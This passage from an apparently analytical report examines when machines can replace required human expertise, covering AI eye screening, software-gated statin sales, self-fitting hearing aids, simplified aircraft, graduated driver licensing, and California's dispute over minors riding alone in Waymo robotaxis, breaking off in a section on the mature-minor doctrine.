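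*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. This is a strong reason to let clinic staff run the exam, since a specialist can't help a patient who never turns up. But follow-up is easily neglected, and only 64% of those with a positive AI result went on to see an eye specialist.

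Such systems also vary more than the first trial suggests. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on images from almost 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Declining to give a result can also cause problems, and is safe only if the patients turned away can be examined elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Google researchers led by Beede (2020) found that a different system rejected 21% of 1,838 images taken in Thai clinics, often because of poor lighting. Nurses then had to send patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurses saw no sign of disease.

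### Medicines and hearing aids without an appointment

Prescription requirements stop people from buying certain drugs until a clinician has checked that the drug suits them. For some drugs, software might do that check instead. The FDA's rule *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) allows a drug to be sold without a prescription, subject to an extra condition, when a label alone would not be enough for people to choose or use it safely. The condition might be a questionnaire the buyer must complete. The manufacturer must show that the condition works and report failures to apply it.

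In the TACTiC trial (2024), Nissen and colleagues tested a web application for people seeking to buy the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin. The 1,196 participants entered details of their health, medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol, and were then either allowed to buy the drug, told to ask a doctor first or told not to take it. Their initial results matched a clinician's assessment in 90.7% of cases, and their eventual use of the drug was appropriate in 98.1%. Average "bad" cholesterol fell by about 35% over six months. Everybody used the application, so the trial doesn't show whether patients with an ordinary prescription would have done better.

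The software's weakness is that it relies entirely on what people enter. An AED measures the heart directly, but a questionnaire can't detect a misremembered blood pressure reading or an omitted medicine. Someone who is refused can also try again with different answers. Users therefore still need to know their own medical facts and be willing to report them.

The United States went further with hearing aids. In August 2022 its drug regulator finalised a rule that lets shops sell some hearing aids without an exam or fitting, as RAPS's *FDA creates new category of OTC hearing aids, issues PSAP guidance* reports. The rule covers adults with mild to moderate hearing loss, the group Congress had in mind in a 2017 law, according to RAPS's *FDA issues proposed OTC hearing aid rule*. Wearers of self-fitting models take a hearing test on a phone, and software sets the amplification. The rule also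 caps how loud the devices can be.

*Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid Compared With an Audiologist-Fitted Hearing Aid* (De Sousa and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 64 adults to fit their own hearing aids or have an audiologist fit them. The self-fitting group rated the benefit somewhat higher after two weeks, but after six weeks the groups did not differ meaningfully. However, the self-fitting group could get remote support during the trial, and six weeks is short for something people wear for years. An earlier trial, *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes in Older Adults* (Humes and colleagues, 2017), found that people who chose their own preset aids heard about as well as people whose aids were fitted by an audiologist, but only 55% wanted to keep their aids afterwards, compared with 81% of the audiologist-fitted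 group.

An audiologist fitting a hearing aid may also notice that the hearing loss comes from something dangerous, such as a tumour affecting one ear. The fitting software doesn't check for that. Regulators rely on warnings on the box that tell buyers to see a doctor about symptoms like sudden or one-sided hearing loss, which leaves buyers to do a small part of the diagnosis themselves.

### Aircraft that won't let the pilot lose control

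Aviation regulators have been more cautious. In 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification*, which lets sport pilots fly a much wider range of aircraft. A sport pilot's licence can take as little as 20 hours of flying, half the minimum for a private licence. The rule also recognises simplified flight controls, where the pilot chooses the flight path and the computer moves the control surfaces and adjusts the power. The design must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does and give the pilot a quick, safe way to end the flight.

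Sport pilots may now fly helicopters, but only ones with simplified controls. They still need a licence, instruction, a test and training on the particular model, because they, rather than the computer, decide whether to take off in worsening weather or with too little fuel. This division of work is sensible. But the rules for certifying the new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so there is no useful accident record yet to show how much training the simplified controls can safely replace.

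### When a lower requirement is safe

| Case | What the machine does | What it blocks or withholds | Cost of waiting for an expert | When a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Chooses shock or no shock | Shocks for unsuitable rhythms | Often death within minutes | Soon if it won't start; a misread rhythm only when someone reviews the recording |
| Retinal screening | Chooses referral or another test in a year | Results from poor images | Small for a few weeks, serious if the patient never goes | Perhaps years later |
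| Nonprescription statin | Judges suitability from answers | Sales to unsuitable buyers | Usually small over weeks | A blood test shows the effect, but a wrong answer may stay hidden |
| Self-fitted hearing aid | Sets amplification | Excessive loudness | Months or years of poor hearing | At once for a bad fit, much later for missed disease |
| Simplified aircraft | Keeps the aircraft under control | Dangerous control inputs | Usually none, since the flight can wait | Often at once |

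The most important feature of these devices is their narrow task, because it lets testers measure how often a device is wrong before the public relies on it. An AED reads one signal and makes one choice, and physicians can label thousands of recordings to check it. Narrowness also has a drawback, since a specialist examining a diabetic patient's eyes might notice glaucoma, which the retinal system will not report.

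Blocking dangerous uses ranks a close second, and it works best when the device measures the relevant facts itself. An AED's user can't override its assessment. The rosuvastatin application is weaker on this point, and the hearing aid can limit the volume but can't detect a tumour.

When delay is dangerous, as it is for a bystander who would otherwise wait for an ambulance, accepting more errors is justified, although the urgency doesn't make them rarer. A similar but less urgent argument applies to retinal screening, because many patients would otherwise get no exam. A weekend flight isn't an emergency, which is a good reason for aviation to move more slowly.

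The main value of a visible failure is that regulators and manufacturers can correct the next device. Visibility helps least at the moment of use. A passenger in a falling aircraft, for example, knows something is wrong but can't do much about it. A rescuer would seldom suspect that an AED had missed a treatable rhythm, because most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die anyway, but investigators can find out from the heart trace the device stores. Systems whose failures emerge years later need such records even more, along with someone who has a duty to read them.

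### How much of this applies to general-purpose AI

The evidence supports removing a requirement for a particular task done with a particular device, but not removing one because an AI is generally capable. A general-purpose model might answer a question about a rash, draft a will and book a flight, and no set of test cases covers everything that people will ask. Strong average results would be weak evidence of how the model handles unusual requests, just as the AED's excellent results on ordinary fibrillation were weak evidence of how it would handle rarer rhythms in children.

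A general model is also harder to rely on to withhold help. It can decline a request or tell someone to see a doctor, but it usually works from the user's description, as the rosuvastatin questionnaire does. A good model could ask follow-up questions that a fixed questionnaire lacks, and might notice a problem outside the original request. That is an advantage over narrow devices, but someone still has to measure how reliably models do this.

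The harm from delay varies too much for a single rule. Immediate advice about a choking child could be worth having even from an imperfect system. A contract can normally wait until a lawyer has read it, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the parties are in dispute.

A provider could use a general model to build a narrow service that is much more like an AED. The provider could limit the service to one decision, take readings directly from instruments, test a fixed version and send doubtful cases to an available person. The FDA's complaint about unreported changes to AEDs would apply even more strongly to such a service, because a software update can change every copy overnight. An open-ended assistant might do the same task just as well, but users could move it on to an untested task without noticing.

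## Graduated driving licences: skill, age and risk

Beginners have to drive in traffic before anyone can tell whether they are safe in it, so graduated driver licensing starts them in the safest conditions and adds the dangerous ones later. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most American states and Canadian provinces now have one. Crashes killed 22,997 Americans aged 15 to 19 between 2015 and 2023, and 12,597 of them were driving, according to *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens* (2026).

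Graduated licensing schemes are useful for thinking about AI because they treat unskilled driving and reckless driving as separate problems, and an automated driver may solve only one of them.

### How the stages work

In the learner stage, beginners drive only with a fully licensed adult beside them, who can warn them about hazards they miss. This stage has a minimum length, often six months, to leave time for practice. In the intermediate stage, new drivers can go out alone but face limits on driving late at night, carrying young passengers, or both. These limits keep them away from the most dangerous trips while they learn to spot hazards unaided. A full licence lifts the limits.

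The UK's first graduated licence scheme began in Northern Ireland on 1 October 2026, as Jervis reports in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*. Under the rules in the Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing*, learners must wait at least six months before the practical test and complete a training programme and logbook, which an instructor or supervising driver signs. For six months after passing, drivers under 24 may carry only one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 pm and 6 am. Immediate family don't count towards the limit, and it doesn't apply if an experienced driver aged 21 or over sits in front. New drivers must display an R plate for two years but are no longer limited to 45 mph.

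The department wants drivers who are "safe, and not just technically competent". Drivers aged 17 to 23 hold 8% of Northern Ireland's licences but account for 24% of its fatal or serious collisions. Honest John's *New curfews for young drivers* (2026) reports calls for the rest of the UK to adopt similar rules. Northern Ireland's scheme is too new to have results of its own.

### Practice and age

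New drivers improve quickly. Figures collected by the US National Academies show 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles during the first 250 miles after licensing, falling to 1.3 by 750 miles. Crash rates also fell by 41% between the first and seventh months and by 60% over two years. People don't mature much in six months, so most of the early improvement probably comes from practice.

Age matters as well as experience. In *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, Masten (2011) reproduces data showing that new drivers aged 16 to 19 crashed more often than older beginners in every month of the first two years after licensing. In *Effects of age and experience on young driver crashes*, McCartt, Mayhew and colleagues (2009) reviewed eleven studies that tried to separate the effects of age and experience. They concluded that each has an important independent effect, even after allowing for how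 far people drive. The reasons for the age effect are unclear. People who get a licence at 16 may differ from those who wait until 20 in how much they need to drive, for example, as well as in maturity.

Practice teaches drivers more than steering and braking. The National Academies note that young drivers crash mostly because they lose attention, fail to recognise hazards or drive too fast for the conditions. Masten likewise argues that the mistakes of 16- and 17-year-olds look more like those of people learning a difficult skill than like deliberate risk-taking.

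Lessons alone don't seem to prevent young drivers' crashes. A review of nine studies, described in *Is driver education contributing towards road safety*, found no compelling evidence that high-school driver education prevents crashes. The courses seemed to increase crashes among young people by getting them licensed earlier. A randomised trial in Pennsylvania, described in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025), should give a firmer answer. The plan is to assign 999 learners to professional driving lessons, online hazard training or a course that doesn't teach hazard skills.

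### Young passengers and late nights

The best evidence that skill is only part of the problem comes from studies of passengers. Chen and colleagues (2000), as summarised by Masten, found that 16- and 17-year-old drivers were between 40% and 207% more likely to die when carrying teenagers, depending on how many were in the car. Liebelt's *Teen Passengers Up Risk for Fatal Accidents for Novice Drivers* reports a similar pattern in a later study by the American motoring organisation AAA. One passenger under 21 raised the driver's risk of death by 44%, two doubled it, and three or more quadrupled it. A passenger aged 35 or over cut the risk by 62%.

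A teenager can handle a car equally well whoever the passengers are, so poor handling can't easily explain these differences. Some of the gap may arise because trips with friends differ from trips with parents. But in a study Masten cites, researchers observed that teenagers drove faster and followed other cars more closely when they had teenage passengers, particularly male ones. The AAA Foundation (2018) also mentions distraction, which can cause a crash even when the driver isn't trying to show off.

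Driving at night is another danger. Americans aged 16 and 17 do about 15% of their driving between 9 pm and 6 am, but almost 40% of their fatal crashes happen then, which makes a fatal crash nearly four times as likely at night for the same amount of driving. Darkness itself raises the risk only moderately, according to research Masten cites, so tiredness and the kinds of trips people take at night probably contribute. *The potential impact of Graduated Driver Licensing in Northern Ireland*, a forecast by the British transport research company TRL, describes limits on passengers and night driving as traditionally the most effective parts of graduated licensing.

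### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

The main review of the evidence is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), published by the Cochrane Collaboration. Most of the 34 studies it covers found fewer crashes. After adjustment for trends among other drivers, the median fall in 16-year-olds' crashes per head was 15.5%, with results from 8% to 27%. The median fall in their injury crashes per head was 21%, with a wider range of 2% to 46%.

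In one programme, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. But crashes among drivers aged 25 and over fell by 13% in the same period, so Russell and colleagues credited the programme with only 21 percentage points of the drop. All the studies compared whole populations, which makes it hard to rule out other causes. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, a later meta-analysis, combined five studies and found 19% fewer accidents, but rated the evidence as low quality.

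Part of the benefit comes from keeping teenagers off the road. If $C$ is the number of crashes, $P$ the number of teenagers and $D$ the number with licences, then

$$\frac{C}{P}=\frac{C}{D}\times\frac{D}{P}$$

A graduated licensing scheme can reduce crashes per teenager by making teenage drivers safer or by reducing the number who drive. Where studies reported both measures, Russell and colleagues found that crashes per licensed driver fell less than crashes per teenager. Having fewer teenage drivers can still reduce deaths, but that reduction isn't evidence that teenagers have learned to drive better.

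Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers*, looked for effects on older teenagers too. They used American data from 1986 to 2007 and fitted, in simplified form,

$$\ln E[Y_{st}]=\ln N_{st}+\alpha_s+\beta G_{st}+X_{st}\gamma$$

for each age. $Y_{st}$ is the number of drivers of that age in fatal crashes in state $s$ during quarter $t$, and $N_{st}$ is the number of people of that age. $G_{st}$ equals one if the state limited both night driving and passengers, and zero if it had none of the main elements of graduated licensing. As in the midwife study, the model allows for lasting differences between states ($\alpha_s$) and other influences ($X_{st}$), here including seat-belt laws and adult crash rates. The ratio $e^\beta$ compares fatal crashes with and without a strong scheme, so a value below one means fewer crashes.

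| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Ratio under a strong scheme | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.01 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.13 |

For all four ages together the ratio was 0.97 (interval 0.92 to 1.03), so there may have been no overall benefit. MDedge, a medical news service, gives the published totals for strong and weak schemes combined as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. The increase at 18 offsets about four-fifths of the reduction at 16, so studies of younger teenagers alone can make the schemes look too good. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, which covered only 15- to 17-year-olds, found 30% lower fatal crash rates under laws rated good than under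 laws rated poor.

Nobody knows for certain why crashes rose at 18. Some teenagers may wait until then to get a licence because most states' restrictions no longer apply. Others may reach 18 with less practice because the rules limited their driving.

The AAA Foundation's *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (2014) followed new drivers in California and North Carolina for three years and found that people licensed at 17 or older crashed about as often under graduated licensing as before it. So older beginners probably hadn't become worse drivers, which makes it more likely that there were simply more of them. However, the study covered only two states and didn't analyse fatal crashes separately. It also found that people licensed at 18 were more likely to have an injury crash in their first year than people licensed at any other age.

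Waiting until 18 to get a licence doesn't seem to make new drivers better prepared. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants under 18, who had to complete driver training and follow graduated licensing rules, did better on the licence exam than the older applicants who were exempt.

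### What an automated driver removes

Riders in a fully driverless car need neither handling skill nor hazard perception, so they can skip the supervised practice and the road test. Drivers who use assistance systems get less practice at the controls but still need hazard perception, which people learn largely by driving. A 17-year-old who has always let such a system steer could struggle to notice its mistakes.

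The AI also removes the risk that friends will distract a young driver or encourage them to show off by speeding. Passengers could still persuade each other not to wear seat belts, but a limit on young passengers is a clumsy way to prevent that. The night-time passenger limit therefore loses its road-safety purpose in a fully driverless car.

Driverless cars could also produce more late beginners. Someone who rides in them until 25, then moves somewhere without the service, would be mature but have no driving practice. In most American states this person could pass a test and drive unsupervised at night with a car full of friends the same day, because graduated licensing covers only people under 18. As more people put off learning to drive, it will make more sense to base the restrictions on experience than on age.

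### Giving permission in stages

Graduated licensing suggests a general way to authorise people or machines of uncertain competence, whether drivers or AI clinicians, by allowing the safer uses first and widening them as evidence accumulates. The schemes often use time instead of evidence. Masten found the largest net reduction in fatal crashes where learners had to hold a permit for nine to twelve months, but no benefit from requiring a set number of supervised hours. Officials can seldom check the hours a family logs, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. New Zealand will introduce online logging in January 2027, according to SunLive's *Full licence test scrapped for most Kiwis* (2026). This will make hours easier to record, but the records will not necessarily be more accurate.

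Graduated licensing schemes may work mostly by keeping beginners out of danger while the limits last. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence*, a plan for a trial of training teenagers and their parents, attributes the schemes' success primarily to later licensing and fewer opportunities to crash. That is still a good reason to have the schemes, but completing a stage may not make someone ready for the next, so regulators shouldn't assume it does.

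People can also wait out a restriction without learning anything, so it helps to prevent this. Australian schemes typically cover everyone under 25 (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). In Northern Ireland, the six-month learning period has no upper age limit.

Ireland had the opposite problem, with learners repeatedly renewing their permits instead of taking the test. The Irish Times' *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (2026) reports that 73,000 people were on at least their third permit, and 35,000 of them had booked a test before the deadline. The government had first planned to close the loophole 13 years earlier.

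Some governments are dropping the final driving exam. New Zealand will abolish its full-licence test for most drivers in January, and British Columbia ended its second road test for eligible novices on 19 October 2026, according to *New BC Driving Licence Rules Effective October 19 Make It Easier* (Sekhon, 2026). Exams are imperfect, but a short period without a crash is also weak evidence of safe driving. If a driver crashes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of no crash in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. At 1.3 crashes per 10,000 miles, someone who drives 3,000 miles in six months has a 68% chance of a clean record. A driver with twice that crash rate still has a 46% chance.

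An AI driver can build up evidence much faster than a human learner. A thousand cars running the same software at an average of 15 miles an hour cover 3,000 miles in 12 minutes, and every mile is evidence about the same driver. Fatal crashes are so rare that regulators would still need a very large number of miles to estimate how often the software causes them, and millions of miles on dry roads would reveal little about how it drives in snow. A regulator could start by allowing the cars on slower streets in good weather, then permit each harder condition once the fleet has a record in similar ones.

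Permission to drive also has to be revocable. In Northern Ireland, carrying an unauthorised passenger can bring a £1,000 fine and three penalty points. A new driver who collects six points within two years loses the licence and must retake the test, so two such offences are enough. But the department expects parents and young people to do most of the enforcement, and Masten notes that American police typically can't stop a driver just for a suspected breach of these limits. A driverless fleet can log every trip, which makes breaches much easier to find.

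Withdrawing permission from an AI is also harder because suspending a version of the software could strand everyone who depends on the fleet, while suspending a teenager takes only one driver off the road. Regulators might therefore hesitate. If they have granted permission condition by condition, they can withdraw it the same way, for example by banning the cars from driving in heavy rain until the provider fixes the fault.

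## Who needs a licence, or an adult, in a driverless car

A passenger needs no driving licence in a car that never requires anyone to take over. If the car might require it, the person behind the wheel needs a licence, even if they are reading a book while the car drives. Both kinds of car are called self-driving, so lawmakers have had to distinguish between them.

### Cars that may hand control back

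Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A 2025 draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* gives the usual definitions. A Level 2 system needs a driver who supervises it continuously. At Level 3, the driver can stop controlling the car but has to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a particular area or type of weather, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Robotaxis are Level 4. At the time of the draft, the only self-driving system Californians could buy for their own use was a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz.

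Level 3 automation depends on how quickly people can start driving again. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who were busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

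*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, found that people take over faster in an emergency and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less warning decided sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

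Alcohol makes people worse at taking over from an automated car. Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) gave 36 people either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood level of 0.05% or 0.08%, the legal limit in most American states. At 0.08%, they took longer to resume driving and controlled the car less well. The effects at 0.05% were weaker and less certain. These results come mainly from simulators, where people expect something to happen, so a driver who has not had to take over in six months might do worse.

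A simple model shows what the licence contributes. Let $h$ be the number of times per mile that the car asks for help, $T$ the time the person needs to regain proper control, $\tau$ the warning the car gives, and $m$ the chance that it can stop safely if nobody responds in time. The rate of dangerous failures per mile is then

$$r=h\,P(T>\tau)\,(1-m)$$

Skill, sobriety and attention reduce the middle term, the chance that the person is too slow. If the car can always stop itself safely, $m$ equals one and it doesn't matter who sits in the driver's seat. If the car can stop itself safely only some of the time, it still needs a licensed driver.

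### How British law divides the two

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of a car that may hand back control becomes a "user-in-charge" once the self-driving feature is on. Prosecutors can't charge that person over the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. Users also keep duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance.

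The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that a user-in-charge be qualified and fit to drive. Someone who has drunk too much to drive an ordinary car is therefore unfit to be a user-in-charge. Under the Act, the car should also cope safely if the user fails to respond, which is sensible because some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took a long time to do so.

On a "no-user-in-charge" journey, everyone in the car is a passenger, and passengers don't need a licence because they have no legal duties that require one. A licensed operator has to oversee the trip, and any remote staff who assist the car work for that operator.

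In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British motorists can't yet rely on the protection for users-in-charge.

American states differ on whether a driverless car needs a licensed person. Florida law requires no licensed human operator for a fully autonomous vehicle and treats the driving system as the operator. Texas also dropped the licence requirement, in 2017, but made the system's owner responsible for traffic offences. That same year, New York passed a law on testing self-driving cars that required a licensed person inside throughout. New York's rule makes sense for a car that hasn't yet been shown to drive competently, but applying it to passengers in a proven service would exclude many of the people who need the service most.

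### Blind, disabled and drunk passengers

In its 2020 order allowing companies to charge for driverless rides, the CPUC set a goal of extending the benefits of driverless cars to people with disabilities, including blind people and those who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. Companies must submit a passenger safety plan explaining how riders will find the right car, get in and out, and reach staff during the trip. These measures must work for passengers with impaired vision or limited mobility.

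Los Angeles's transport department went further and asked for "universal design", meaning a service that anyone could use without modification. It argued that building this in from the start would avoid expensive changes later. Companies replied that detailed requirements could discourage new ideas and delay the industry. The commission declined to define accessibility or set targets, but it required quarterly reports that include the number of requests for wheelchair-accessible rides that went unfilled because no suitable vehicle was available. An opinion piece, Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020), argued that encouraging universal design early could have prevented persistent breaches of disability law.

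The city had the better argument about wheelchairs. Abolishing the licence requirement doesn't help a passenger who can't get through the door, and there is no driver to unfold a ramp or fasten the chair. Blind passengers need fewer changes to the vehicle, but they have to find it. Waymo, which runs most of California's robotaxis, lets riders sound the horn so they can walk towards the car, according to Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*.

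That document records the commission staff's August 2026 approval of Waymo's expansion into more of the state. Groups that wrote in support included the National Federation of the Blind of California, the LightHouse for the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Supporters generally cited better access for disabled people and fewer crashes, including those caused by impaired drivers. The drink-driving argument is strongest when the passenger would otherwise have driven, and weaker when the robotaxi replaces a bus or a human-driven taxi.

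### California's dispute over minors

California is still arguing over whether a 15-year-old may ride alone, and the confusion goes back to the 2020 order. Few of the companies and agencies that commented on it said much about minors, and Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox, asked the commission to address the subject later. In the discussion section, the commissioners noted that the state prohibited unaccompanied minors in self-driving passenger services and wrote that "This prohibition will continue". But the numbered paragraph that companies have to follow is narrower. It requires them to make sure that nobody under 18 can charter (book) one of their cars, and doesn't mention who may ride.

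Some parents have sent their children alone in Waymo robotaxis, although the company's terms forbid it. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle report, describes a couple who sent their 15-year-old daughter across San Francisco after putting the app on her phone and linking it to her father's account. Another mother said robotaxis had become vital transport for her children, aged 14 and 11. Waymo's cameras can help staff spot these trips, but the company relies partly on customers' honesty.

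On 27 March 2026 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include Uber and Lyft drivers, filed a complaint with the commission. According to CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), the union alleged lost business for its drivers and safety risks to its members and their children. It asked for financial penalties, more requirements and the suspension of Waymo's permit.

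In May, Waymo admitted that unaccompanied minors had used its cars, but denied that this broke the law. It argued that the order limits who can book a ride, not who can take one. On this reading, when a father books a car for his daughter, he is the principal and she is the person served, so only his age matters. Waymo also argued that the union could not complain on behalf of drivers who had themselves carried unaccompanied minors against the rules, a defence known as "unclean hands".

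Waymo's reading fits the words of the numbered order, but little else. The commissioners clearly thought they were continuing a ban on the rides themselves. Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) quotes another sentence from the decision: "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle". It also reports that the commission rejected Waymo's request to change the rule. In the 2025 draft, CPUC staff called the practice "explicitly disallowed". Before they approved Waymo's expansion, staff asked how the company kept unaccompanied minors out. Huneycutt records that Waymo described its age requirement for accounts, its methods of detecting minors in the car and its penalties for customers. Still, a company facing suspension can fairly ask the commission to judge it by the order's exact words.

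A win for the union would not settle what the rule should be, because a complaint case can punish past breaches but the commission makes new rules in separate proceedings. The commission opened one on self-driving passenger services in August 2025 and included unaccompanied minors among its subjects (CPUC, 2025). In September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed rules on several of the other subjects, including airports, but left minors to a later decision. In December, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reported that the commission had voted 5–0 to allow airport rides.

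As of December 2026, an adult still has to make the booking. The commission has not lifted its ban on minors riding alone, and nobody has ruled on whether Waymo broke that ban. Under the timetable set in August, the two sides were to file their main arguments in the complaint case on 7 December and their replies on 23 December. A decision is due within 60 days after that.

Since July 2025, Waymo has offered accounts in Phoenix, Arizona, for riders aged 14 to 17. Each account is linked to a parent or guardian, who can follow the trip. Waymo says hundreds of Phoenix families use these accounts every week.

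### What the age limit protects

None of these passengers needs to drive, so an age limit has to serve some other purpose. The most obvious is to protect minors. If something goes wrong, "there's no one there to protect them", said Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver and a parent, when the union announced its complaint (Daily Journal, *Complaint alleges Waymo illegally transported minors in driverless vehicles*).

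During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed. One 14-year-old who had planned to ride home couldn't book a car and spent an hour and a half on public transport. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). San Francisco's county transport authority had already advised keeping the ban on unaccompanied minors because the industry was so new.

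These are good reasons to require some competence from a child who rides alone. The child should be able to call for help, follow instructions and judge whether to get out of a stopped car. Most six-year-olds can't do this but many 14-year-olds can, so an age limit of 18 is too high. Better support would also help. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, manufacturers of driverless cars have had to provide an emergency line for officials since July 2026, along with a voice link that lets officials near the car talk to a remote human operator. An official could use that link to find out whom to call about a frightened child.

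California requires stricter background checks for ride-hailing companies that mainly carry minors. A driverless car has no driver to check, but a child could still meet other strangers. The 2020 order allows companies to apply to offer shared rides between customers who don't know each other, which would be a bad idea for a child travelling alone. Remote staff can also talk to passengers, and the commission has asked whether those who deal with minors need background checks.

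An age limit can also ensure that the company has a responsible adult to contact. In a 2016 plan reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Uber told the commission that a driver who arrived to find a child alone might reasonably decide that the safest course was to complete the trip and report it afterwards. A driverless service faces the same choice if it detects a minor mid-journey, since ending the ride could leave the child on an unfamiliar street. Staff can handle this much better if they already know the rider's age and have a parent's number. California's ban makes that less likely, because parents who ignore it have a reason to hide their children's ages.

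Drivers also want fair competition. "They should follow the same rule that we follow!" Castellanos said in *Rideshare drivers say Waymo is giving rides to unaccompanied kids* (Stone, 2026). The demand is fair, but it doesn't show that the rule protects children. In December 2024, the commission adopted new conditions for ride-hailing companies that carry unaccompanied minors, covering background checks, live tracking for parents, safe pickup and driver training. It could apply the same conditions to robotaxis wherever the risk is the same, leaving out those that concern only a human driver. Drivers and robotaxis could then compete for these passengers.

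Parents compare the robotaxi with the other ways their children might get home. Some told the Chronicle that they trusted it more than a human ride-hailing driver or a 16-year-old friend who had just got a licence, and teenage passengers do make a new driver's trip more dangerous. One mother said that if her daughter called from the beach at ten at night, after the mother had had a martini, she wouldn't tell the girl to take the bus. The ban could easily make the child less safe if it led a parent in that position to drive, but its effect on safety is less clear if the child took the bus instead.

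Stricter age checks could also exclude some adults. Uber raised this objection in 2016 to asking every rider for identification, citing a 2006 estimate that up to 11% of American citizens had no government-issued photo ID. A linked teen account avoids much of this problem, because a parent can vouch for the child's age and has less reason than the child to lie about it.

A minimum passenger age of around 14, with a linked parent account and no shared rides, looks more sensible for California than the present ban. The exact age is still a guess. Data from Phoenix could help test it, because Waymo knows which trips there involve teenagers with their own accounts and can count how often they need help. In California, many teenagers' trips look like an adult's in Waymo's records.

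## When a minor can decide: the mature-minor doctrine

The law requires surgeons to be skilled, but patients can consent to surgery if they have the capacity to make the decision. It presumes that adults have this capacity and usually treats minors as lacking it. The mature-minor doctrine is an exception, made mostly by judges, that lets some minors consent to treatment without a parent if they understand it well enough. Because the doctrine has never tested whether patients could perform the treatment themselves, it helps show what people still need when an AI supplies the skill.

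### How judges created the exception

In December 1980 the British health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. The House of Lords ruled against her in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide on treatment ends when a child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what the doctor proposes. Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" to suggest that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set.

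Consenting to contraception required more understanding than consenting to treatment for a broken arm. Scarman expected a girl to understand the health risks of sex at her age, the emotional effects of pregnancy and how her decision might affect her relationship with her parents. Fraser added conditions that did not depend on her intelligence. The doctor had to try to persuade her to tell her parents, and had to believe that she would probably have sex anyway, that her health would suffer without help and that treatment was in her best interests. The department had worried that girls might not see a doctor if they could not do so in confidence.

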